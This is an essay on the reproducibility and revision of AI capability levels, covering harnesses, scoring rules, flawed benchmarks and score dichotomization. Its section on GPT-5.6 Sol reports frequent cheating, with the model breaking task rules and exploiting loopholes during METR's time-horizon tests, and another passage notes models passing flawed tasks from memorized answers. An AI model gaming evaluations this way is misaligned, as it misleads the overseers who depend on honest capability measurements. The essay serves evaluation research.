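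The study has other weaknesses. The developers revised their software three times and then their rules after seeing results for these same releases. Under the earlier rules, the same ratings put none of the releases at zero stripes, 26 at one and four at two. The developers call the scale uncalibrated and treat the 30 releases as a development sample. They also ran every panel themselves. The judges were all Claude models, with no human raters, so they may share the same errors. The first panel could have opened files outside its dossiers, while the panel that matched it on 27 levels could not.

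Even so, the finding about dossiers is convincing, because the developers had good reason to hope for the opposite. Agreement fell to half when they used two versions of their own dossier program. An outside team that wrote its own program might well do no better.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

Capability tests have a similar weakness because their scores can depend on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. On the day GPT-6 Astra's release began, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. If the threshold were 80%, Astra would pass only in the Provider Adapter harness.

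The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between steps. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Keeping this information mattered more than how much the model reasoned. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

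The gap of 37 points is several times larger than the differences of up to 6 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs on software tasks. Two teams could each get the same level every time they repeated their own assessment and still disagree with each other.

A score from a common harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same software. A score from a developer's own harness is closer to what its customers can achieve. OpenAI had made this argument in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

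A gate becomes meaningless when assessors mix scores from the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score of 99.9% in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. News reports then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had done this. The score comparable to Sol's is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but not nearly perfect.

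### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Two teams that test the same model with the same harness and tasks can still get different scores if they define success differently. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the usual scoring rule, which counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the task's rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the results under this rule and two others. The verdicts below use example thresholds of 40 and 100 hours.

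| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 40-hour threshold | 100-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | Below | Below |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | Above | Below |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Above | Above |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which includes both example thresholds. The highest estimate exceeds the range in which METR considers its test reliable (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

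Counting cheating as failure suits a company that wants to know how often an agent does the work as instructed. But it can underestimate what a model is capable of, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate capability, because the model may have fooled the scoring program without doing the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest. It also removed the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. For a safety trigger, it is sensible to calculate all three estimates and treat the model as above the threshold unless all three are below it.

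A written rule doesn't remove the disagreement if teams detect cheating differently. Suppose an agent appears to solve 52 of 100 tasks. A team that identifies two of these as cheating scores it at 50%, which meets a 50% threshold, while a team that identifies six scores it at 46%. OpenAI let METR read Sol's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning the model produces before it answers. A team without this access might well catch fewer cases and report a longer horizon.

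### The MLCommons ladder

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, is working on a scale meant to help companies choose agents. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) defines the scale's levels separately for each task, so one product may be ready to book flights but not to sell cars.

| Level | What the product must show |
|---|---|
| R0, Research Grade | It may be able to do the task |
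| R1, Capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2, Bounded | It stays within its intended tasks |
| R3, Confidential, Controlled and Robust | It protects private data, obeys its user and copes with unusual situations |
| R4, Secure | It resists attacks and misuse |
| R5, Reliable | It behaves consistently and helpfully, and can explain its actions |

The ladder is supposed to have "reliability thresholds", but version 0.1 contains no numbers for them. A 99.9% rate of successful bookings appears in one illustration but isn't a requirement. MLCommons will build the test for a level only after a product seems to have reached the level below. Moving from R0 to testing for R1 depends on a qualitative judgement of results on existing research benchmarks.

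McGregor and colleagues looked at four tasks and placed no agent at R1. They judged results in flight booking, retail orders and telephone support too weak to justify building an R1 test. For running a vending-machine business, they thought the results "may have" been good enough and called for a closer look. The profit target for that task was $10,000, which they describe as arbitrary, so another committee could easily have decided differently. They give no evidence on how often two assessments would agree.

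For the first three tasks, the reported score is how often an agent succeeds four times in a row. Under this rule, an agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 80%, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores only 0.8⁴, or 41%. The rule is useful because, as Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found, agents that can solve a task often don't solve it consistently. But it doesn't make the level more repeatable, because a score of 41% on 100 independent tasks still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

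The ladder's design also depends on the claim that poor results on a research benchmark safely show inability, which the ARC-AGI-3 results call into question. McGregor and colleagues hold this view, though they accept that an agent can do well on such a benchmark by exploiting its structure. Sol's poor results in the official harness were partly due to two settings, so an assessor who relies on a single harness could leave a capable product at R0 and never build the test that would correct the mistake.

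MLCommons plans to keep its test items secret so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders will depend on MLCommons to reproduce a result. Enterprise Bench, a benchmark that the software company DevRev released in July 2026, has four levels, from simple data retrieval (L1) to full autonomy (L4). According to ITmedia's *企業向けAIエージェントシステムのベンチマーク指標「Enterprise Bench」が発表*, its data, scoring criteria and harness are all public, so anyone can try to reproduce a result.

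### What a second team needs

In a repetition, the same team assesses the same agent again with the same materials, so any change in level comes from random variation. In a replication, another team works from the published report, so differences can also come from choices the first team didn't write down.

Suppose an agent's score averages 52% across many teams, and the threshold is 50%. Each team's unwritten choices shift its scores up or down, with a standard deviation of 4 points between teams. Repeated assessments by the same team have a standard deviation of only 1 point. A team that repeats its own assessment then gets the same level about 90% of the time, but two teams agree only 57% of the time. If every team averages enough runs to eliminate the random variation, a team's agreement with itself rises to 100%, but agreement between teams stays at 57% and can rise only if they share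 the same choices.

The cases above suggest which choices a team should fix before testing and then publish.

| Choice | What to publish | Effect of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact model version, harness code, memory settings, reasoning effort and spending limit | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Evidence | The tasks or the rule for drawing them, and everything the graders saw | 11 of 22 levels matched in *AgentStripes* |
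| Irregular runs | How to detect and score cheating, crashes and abstentions | Sol's horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Graders | Model versions, instructions, number of graders and how to combine their ratings | Judges agreed on only 25% of one kind of shortfall |
| Verdict | Thresholds, treatment of uncertainty and undetermined results, and number of attempts | A revised set of rules moved nine releases to zero stripes |

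Model versions need particular care because providers can change the model behind a name. The files of the *AgentStripes* study identified the judges only by such a name. The developers later found in the transcripts that one version of Claude had written 87 of the 90 sets of answers and another version had written the other three.

The stripe scale's reporting rules are a good model for other scales. Besides the number of stripes, a report must include the range, the versions of the method and the judges, the date, the quality of the evidence, and whether the assessor was the developer, a user or an independent party. The level lapses with a new release, and anyone who wants to use it after twelve months has to reassess the agent.

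But the developers have made only the less important materials public. Anyone can download the capability definitions, the judges' instructions and the scoring code. The dossiers and the program that compiles them are available only on request, although the dossiers had more influence on whether levels matched than the choice of judges did. The paper describes how to compile a dossier, but a team working from that description would still have to write its own program.

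Some materials can't be public. An organisation with secret tasks can let a second team run them under supervision or draw a new set of tasks by the same rules. When a company retires a model, nobody can run it again, so a later team can only recalculate the level from stored results. To do so, the team needs the outcome of every run and a record of which runs the first team considered cheating. With those, readers can also apply a different scoring rule. Developers may restrict what an evaluator publishes, as OpenAI did when it required its communications and legal staff to approve METR's post about Sol.

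Ideally, a second team would assess each agent twice, first with the original tasks, harness and instructions, and then with tasks it draws and evidence it compiles itself by following the written rules. Disagreement in the first round would point to random variation, the graders or missing documentation. If the levels matched in the first round but not in the second, they would depend on which tasks or evidence the original team had chosen.

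Such a study needs more agents than anyone has yet used. *AgentStripes* found no disagreement across eight releases, but that result is compatible with up to 37% of levels changing on a repeat. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% would change, a team would need to test 59 agents, some of them close to a threshold, and find no disagreement.

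## What happens when the test or the threshold is revised

If the published procedure has changed since the first assessment, a second team can follow it exactly and still assign the same agent a different level. Evaluators correct faulty tasks, replace leaked ones, add harder ones when agents approach the top score, and fix calculation mistakes. Designers sometimes move the thresholds too. Any of these changes may improve the scale, but reaching Level 3 may then mean something different from what it meant last year.

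### One model on both sides of a five-hour gate

Suppose a level requires a 50% time horizon of at least five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 would have missed this level on METR's original task suite, where its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but reached it on the suite METR introduced in January 2026, where its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could cheat too easily. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new version were unchanged. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old tasks and old software, 270 with the old tasks and new software, and 320 with the new tasks and new software. The change in software therefore seems to have lowered its horizon by 19 minutes and the change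 in tasks to have raised it by 50, though both differences are partly due to chance.

The 95% intervals for the two estimates, 110 to 1,268 minutes and 170 to 729 minutes, both include 300 minutes. A rule that allows undetermined results would have left the model undetermined both times, while a rule based only on the estimate would have moved it up a level because the estimate rose 11%. A week before the new suite came out, METR (2026) had warned that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

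The next change affected only the calculation. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalised steep success curves, so the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. METR (2026) reports that correcting this mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A cut of 6.25% would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 300, and a cut of 20% would lower it to 256. The model could therefore have lost the level again without anyone changing a task or rerunning it.

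Such choices matter most for the strongest models, because the suite has few tasks that they fail and none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones. METR also altered the data to give Opus 4.6 a perfect record on every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. If a level required a horizon of ten hours, Opus 4.6 would have lost that level even though its record had only improved.

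The suite can't support a gate above a certain time horizon. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A level that requires 24 hours couldn't be assigned until the suite has longer tasks, which METR (2026) describes as necessary in a progress report. The lengths of those tasks would also need to be reliable. METR measured how long people take on only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

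### A lower index for the same model

Suppose a model scores 61 on an index that combines several tests, and the same model scores 53 after the index is revised. It would meet a threshold of 60 only on the earlier version. A rival that scores 57 on the later version does better than this model, but would look worse to anyone who compared that score with the old 61.

One model's scores on the old and new versions aren't enough to convert the threshold. If every model lost 8 points, a model that scored 30 on the old version would score 22 on the new one. If every model lost the same proportion of its score, it would score 26. With a threshold of 25 on the new version, the model would miss the level in the first case and reach it in the second.

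Sometimes old index scores can't be converted to new ones. Suppose an index averages a coding test and a test of long documents. One agent scores 90 and 50, for an average of 70, and another scores 65 on both. If a revision gives the document test three times the weight of the coding test, the first agent drops to 60 while the second stays at 65. If the threshold is 63, the first agent now fails and the second still passes, though it used to score lower. A reader could work out what happened only from the separate test scores.

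### Eighty-two flawed tasks and a high threshold

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests for 49 tasks required one particular implementation, those for 26 checked for features missing from the task description, and the other seven tasks had other problems. In one case, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

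If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

| Threshold | Tasks required | What an agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 350 | Solve 84% of the other 418 tasks |
| 80% | 400 | Solve 96% of the other 418 tasks |
| 85% | 425 | Solve all 418 and pass 7 flawed tasks |
| 90% | 450 | Solve all 418 and pass 32 flawed tasks |

An agent must therefore solve nearly all the sound tasks to reach a threshold of 80%, and a threshold of 90% mainly tests whether it can pass tasks it shouldn't be able to pass. The limit of 83.6% is approximate, because some flawed tasks are extremely difficult rather than impossible and the audit skipped the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

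Agents can pass some flawed tasks because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some of the tasks. A fixed set of public tasks can therefore become easier over time.

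Removing the flawed tasks would change agents' scores by different amounts. Suppose two agents each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. The first solved only sound tasks, so its new score is 400 out of 418, or 96%. The second passed 31 flawed tasks from memory, so its score is 369 out of 418, or 88%. Only the first agent would meet a 90% threshold on the corrected version.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built from similar material. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Agents and researchers working together flagged 200 tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. Some of the flagged tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, so correcting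 them could lower an agent's score as well as raise it.

### Freezing a battery for a stated period

The simplest remedy is to change nothing until an announced date. Chojecki asks assessors to keep the anchors fixed for a "leaderboard period". All placements within that period then use the same battery, scoring and thresholds.

Freezing the test means that assessors have to keep using tasks they know to be faulty. It also does nothing about leaks, since developers can train new agents on the old tasks. Even a one-year freeze may be too long when agents improve quickly. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which left about 20% of the tasks unsolved, fewer than the 30% that OpenAI considers broken. During the rest of a one-year freeze, further gains could have come largely from passing broken tasks.

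An assessor can leave the official level unchanged and publish a provisional corrected level beside it. This preserves the series of official levels and warns readers when an agent's level depends on a known mistake.

### Running old agents on the new version

If the same agents take both versions of the test, the effect of the revision is easy to see. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models it had tested on its original suite, and the results show that guessing the effect would have been unreliable.

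| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both versions of GPT-4 would have met a five-minute threshold on the old suite but not on the new one, while GPT-5 would have met a three-hour threshold only on the new one. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts that this slightly changes what it measures.

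To retest a model, METR runs every task six times, checks the runs for cheating and often has to restart them, which takes at least one to two weeks. Testing the 19 remaining models one after another would have taken between four and nine months.

METR could not test some of the older models on the new suite because their developers no longer offered them to the public. Others, such as GPT-3, needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR therefore combined old-suite estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new-suite estimates for later models. The combined record has the same doubling time as the original, 196 days. But if GPT-3.5's estimate would have fallen as much on the new suite as GPT-4's did, the combined record starts too high and understates the growth since then.

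An evaluator who knows that a company is about to retire a model can test it on the new tasks early. METR did this for one version of GPT-4 and for o1-preview, although it had to use the old testing software. This works only if the new tasks are ready before the company retires the model.

### Linking versions through shared tasks

School and licensing tests have the same problem whenever their questions change. The usual solution is to put some of the same questions in both versions and use them to work out how much harder one version is than the other. Testing specialists call this *equating* when it makes scores from the two versions interchangeable.

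Suppose last year's agents averaged 50% on the old battery and 50% on 40 linking tasks that don't count towards the score. This year's agents average 62% on the same linking tasks but only 56% on the new battery. Last year's agents found the linking tasks as hard as the old battery, so this year's agents would probably have scored about 62% on the old battery. The new battery is therefore about 6 points harder, and a threshold of 50% on the old one corresponds to about 44% on the new one. No agent had to take both batteries, so the method works even if last year's agents are all retired.

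Leaked linking tasks can lead evaluators to set the wrong threshold. Suppose this year's agents have seen the answers to 10 of the 40 linking tasks and solve 80% of those, but only 56% of the other 30. Their average is still 62%. Without the leak they would have averaged 56%, the same as on the new battery, so the two batteries are equally hard and the threshold should have stayed at 50%. Lowering it to 44% would promote agents that don't meet the original standard. Evaluators therefore have to keep linking tasks secret, which gets harder as more agents attempt them on their developers' servers, and check whether any of the tasks has become unusually easy for newer agents.

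A more flexible method uses item response theory, which assigns each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and calculates the chance of success from both. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so a threshold may need converting when the analysis is redone. If two shared tasks have difficulties of −1 and 1 in the old analysis but 0 and 3 in the new one, an old value *x* becomes 1.5*x* + 1.5, and a threshold of 0.4 becomes 2.1. In practice, an evaluator would fit this conversion to many shared tasks.

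In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used this theory to put METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models on one scale. Their results show that tasks measured in the same unit can still be hard to compare, though they didn't link two versions of the test. Difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this changed the estimates most for models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases by more than METR's original uncertainty intervals. It also predicted success on held-out tasks better, so the old placements of those models may well have been less accurate.

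Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that tasks longer than today's will follow the same pattern. A link made with tasks of up to eight hours may be of little use for a threshold at a hundred hours. Error also accumulates with each link. If each has an independent standard error of 2 points, a threshold carried through four revisions has a standard error of 4 points.

### Version numbers

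A version number is easy to add and prevents the worst confusion. METR labels its horizons as version 1.0 or 1.1 and keeps a dated list of changes. But the March correction didn't get a new version number, so two different horizons for the same model can both be labeled 1.1. On the same page, an answer about what horizons mean still lists GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes, which is much closer to its old result of 138 minutes than to the 214 minutes it first got on version 1.1.

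A complete label has to identify the tasks, the calculation and the thresholds, for example "Level 3 (tasks 1.1, calculation of March 2026, thresholds of 2025)". This is too long for a headline, but a database can store it easily. The label doesn't show whether Level 3 on one version is harder than Level 3 on the next. Finding that out requires rerunning agents or linking the versions, and a scale that changes every few months may have too few agents on each version to do either well.

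### Thresholds that tighten over time

Chojecki writes that "domains may tighten thresholds over time", which keeps a level hard to reach as agents improve. A planning score that impressed companies in 2025 may be ordinary by 2028, and a buyer who wants the best available agents will prefer a level with the tighter threshold.

Moving a threshold makes levels a misleading record of progress. Suppose the best agent's planning score rises from 0.68 to 0.73 in a year. That would meet the original AAI-3 planning threshold of 0.70, but if the threshold has risen to 0.75, the record would show no change despite the improvement. An unchanged agent can also lose its level, as Self-Improving would if the memory threshold rose above its score of 0.51. And since thresholds can tighten separately in each domain, AAI-2 in banking may come to mean something different from AAI-2 in software.

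New anchors can make a threshold harder to meet without changing the published number. With anchors of 0.40 and 0.90, a planning score of 0.50 requires a raw result of 0.65. If assessors raise the low anchor to 0.50 because the reference agent has improved, the same score requires a raw result of 0.70. Readers could easily miss this change, which is a good reason for Chojecki's rule that assessors always show the raw results too.

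After a revision, old and new placements remain comparable if assessors recompute the old ones. This may take a few minutes or be impossible, depending on what changed and which records they kept.

| What changed | What recomputing an old placement requires |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | The agent's scores on every axis |
| Anchors | The raw results |
| Faulty tasks removed | The outcome of every run on every task |
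| Scoring rules | The agent's outputs or full logs |
| New tasks added | The agent itself, or a reliable link |

A new threshold alone therefore does not justify a break in the record. The assessor can publish two levels for each agent, the one it received at the time and the one it would receive under the new threshold. Alternatively, the designers can keep the old thresholds and add a level above them. No agent's past placement changes, and the top level can be as demanding as the designers want, provided the test battery can still distinguish between agents at that level.

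Raising the threshold for a safety trigger loosens the requirement rather than tightening it. If a developer must add protections once a model scores 50%, moving the threshold to 60% lets more capable models go without them. A rule that lets domains "tighten" thresholds should therefore state which direction counts as tighter.

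## Levels and continuous scores as records of progress

A list of levels records less than the scores behind it, even if the tests and thresholds never change. A *continuous score*, a number reported with its uncertainty, preserves differences within a level, but it has its own faults.

### What cutting a score discards

On planning alone, Chojecki's thresholds put agents that score 0.69 and 0.71 at different levels, but agents that score 0.51 and 0.69 at the same level.

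MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002), describe the same distortion in psychology, where researchers often split people into "high" and "low" groups. The split weakens the correlation between the scores and anything else. If scores follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship with some outcome, the correlation after the split is

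*r* × *h*/√(*pq*),

where *r* is the original correlation, *p* and *q* are the shares of cases above and below the cut, and *h* is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. For a split at the median, this is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. The table applies the formula to agents whose scores have a correlation of 0.60 with their success in real jobs.

| Share of agents above the cut | Correlation multiplied by | 0.60 becomes |
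|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen pointed out in 1983 that splitting continuous scores into two groups is like throwing away data. In an example from MacCallum and colleagues, a study of 50 people has an 84% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. If the scores are split at the median into high and low groups, the chance falls to 63%, the same as keeping the full scores but discarding 18 of the 50 people.

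A ladder with several levels loses less of the correlation, provided agents are spread across it. Five levels with equal numbers of agents preserve about 94% of the correlation, but three levels that hold 5%, 90% and 5% of agents preserve only 65%. Real ladders can be even more lopsided, and *AgentStripes* put 17 of the 18 releases with a definite level on the same one.

Splitting scores into levels can also make an irrelevant axis look important. MacCallum and colleagues constructed data for 100 cases in which one variable predicted the outcome and a second, correlated with the first, added nothing to the prediction. After they split both variables at the median, the second had a statistically significant effect. If planning and memory scores were related in this way, someone who had only "high" and "low" levels for each could wrongly conclude that memory matters in addition to planning.

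In small samples, the loss is easy to miss. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.10, and the median split increased the measured correlation in 4,126 of them. Studies of agents often have no more than a few dozen cases, so a finding that levels predict success better than scores could well be due to chance.

Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, makes an exception for splitting scores that are highly skewed or have a nonlinear relationship with the outcome. MacCallum and colleagues would still keep the full scores and fit a curve, because a split hides the nonlinearity. Theirs is the better argument for research, since a curve can reveal a step that a split can only assume. If companies found that agents were useless below a planning score of 0.70 and equally useful at any score above it, a level with that threshold would discard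 nothing of interest to them, but someone would need the continuous scores to discover this.

### The same gain at different thresholds

The No Child Left Behind Act set US schools the goal of making every pupil proficient, and most states measured progress by the percentage of pupils above a cut score. Ho (2008) criticised this measure in *The problem with “proficiency”* because the same gain can look large or small depending on where the cut score lies.

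Suppose the scores of many agents follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and every agent then gains 5 points.

| Threshold | Agents above it before | Agents above it after | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 points |
| 90 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7 points |

Progress looks almost ten times as large at the middle threshold as at the lowest, because many more agents have scores near 50 than near 10. The number of agents above the highest threshold has risen by three quarters, which could also be reported as dramatic progress.

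Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Suppose closed models average 60 and open-weight models (which anyone can download) average 40, both with a standard deviation of 10, and both groups gain 10 points. Their averages are still 20 points apart, but with a threshold of 50, the gap in the share that passes falls from 68 percentage points to 48. With a threshold of 70, it rises from 16 points to 48. Someone using the lower threshold could conclude that open models are catching up, while someone using the higher one could conclude that they are falling far behind.

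Pass rates and averages can move in opposite directions. If five agents score 20, 40, 48, 52 and 80, their average is 48 and two of them reach a threshold of 50. If their successors score 45, 49, 49, 49 and 90, the average rises to 56.4 but only one agent reaches the threshold. The two measures are easy to confuse. The Shanker Institute's *A Below Basic Understanding Of Proficiency* criticizes a 450-word Washington Post editorial for calling proficiency rates "scores" in at least seven places.

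A level also doesn't reflect progress from a low starting point. Education Next's *The Problem with Proficiency* describes a school where less than a third of students were proficient in reading or mathematics. By that measure the school was failing, yet its students gained two and a half times as much per year in mathematics as those at an average school, and five times as much in English.

### Apparent jumps

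AI researchers had a related dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent from small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mainly from all-or-nothing scoring.

If a model gets each of an answer's *L* parts right with probability *p*, and the answer counts only if every part is right, the chance of success is about *p*^*L*. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must complete 20 independent steps without a mistake.

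| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 18.0 | 12% |
| 95% | 19.0 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The average number of correct steps rises by less than four, while the success rate goes from almost nothing to 82%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of models. With exact-match scoring, the ability to multiply and add seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact matches. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also produced new "emergent abilities"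 in image-processing networks by choosing strict metrics.

Later work found jumps that this explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares exam results with how well models predict text. Performance began to improve only once prediction error fell below a threshold, and the same threshold appeared with continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error.

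The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation, that still show discontinuities under continuous metrics. It also criticises the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. This score divides the full range of results by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cutoff for a jump, although the rise from 20% to 90% is obviously one.

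*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is contested whether abilities appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claimed jump in ability as more convincing if it survives changes to the metric, prompts and data selection, and if researchers can find a mechanism for it.

A level's threshold turns a score into a pass or fail, often after the test has already done the same to each task, so promotion to AAI-2 is no evidence that the agent changed abruptly. Its usefulness can still rise suddenly, because a company gains nothing from an agent that gets 19 of 20 steps right if the wrong step sends a payment to a stranger.

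### The Epoch index on invented ladders

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one continuous score. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The table also includes two invented ladders of capability levels. Ladder A has thresholds at 130, 135, 140 and 170, and ladder B at 145, 155, 160 and 165.

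| Model | Released | ECI | Level on ladder A | Level on ladder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 3 | 4 |

Someone who saw only ladder A would conclude that AI advanced rapidly until the end of 2024 and then stopped. On ladder B, AI stayed at the same level for almost two years and then climbed four levels in less than two years. Progress on the index itself also sped up, but much less than on ladder B. The index rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models, 12 between the next two and 16 between the last two. Epoch AI's own trend, which uses many more models, has been 14 points a year since September 2024.

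I chose these thresholds to mislead, but evenly spaced ones can disagree too.

If there is a level every 10 points starting at 129, GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Astra are at levels 0, 2, 3 and 4. If the levels start at 125 instead, the models are at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5. Lowering every threshold by 4 points therefore reduces the gain from GPT-4 to o1 from two levels to one and increases the gain from GPT-5 to Astra from one level to two, so progress looks faster in the later period instead of the earlier one.

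### What levels do better

The rate of progress on a continuous score depends on its units, which are usually arbitrary. Suppose we convert the Epoch index to a scale on which GPT-4 scores 1 and every 10-point gain on the original index doubles the score. The other three models then score 3.1, 5.4 and 17.4. Annual progress between the last two models is now about nine times as fast as between the first two, compared with 1.7 times on the original index. Both versions rank the models in the same order, so neither is wrong.

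Levels don't have this problem. If the designer converts the thresholds along with the scores, every model reaches each level on the same date as before. Levels can't show how fast a model moved between two thresholds, but a statement such as "this model was the first to reach Level 3" stays true on any scale that keeps the ranking.

A level can also be a commitment. If a company announces in January that any model scoring 160 or above will get an outside audit, it will find it hard to argue in September that 167 isn't much different from 150. Laws, contracts and developers' safety rules need a point at which a duty begins. A continuous score has no such point until someone adds a threshold, and it is better to set it before knowing which products will cross it.

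Most people also find "Level 3" easier to understand than "an index of 150", although they may wrongly assume that the steps between levels are all the same size. Sometimes reaching a standard is what matters, since a pilot who has improved enormously but still can't land safely shouldn't be flying. Education Next's *Let's Hear It For Proficiency* uses the example of passengers wanting a proficient pilot to defend school proficiency rates, while accepting that these rates reflect a school's intake as well as its teaching.

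Continuous scores are compressed near the top of a scale, so they can understate progress there, and there is no single correct way to adjust for this. Chojecki notes that a gain of 0.05 means something different at 0.90 than at 0.50, and offers two conversions that stretch the top of the range. One uses the logarithm of the odds, *c*/(1 − *c*), and makes the gain at 0.90 count 3.7 times as much as the gain at 0.50. The other uses −log(1 − *c*), which reflects the fraction of the remaining shortfall that has been closed, and makes the gain at 0.90 count 6.6 times as much.

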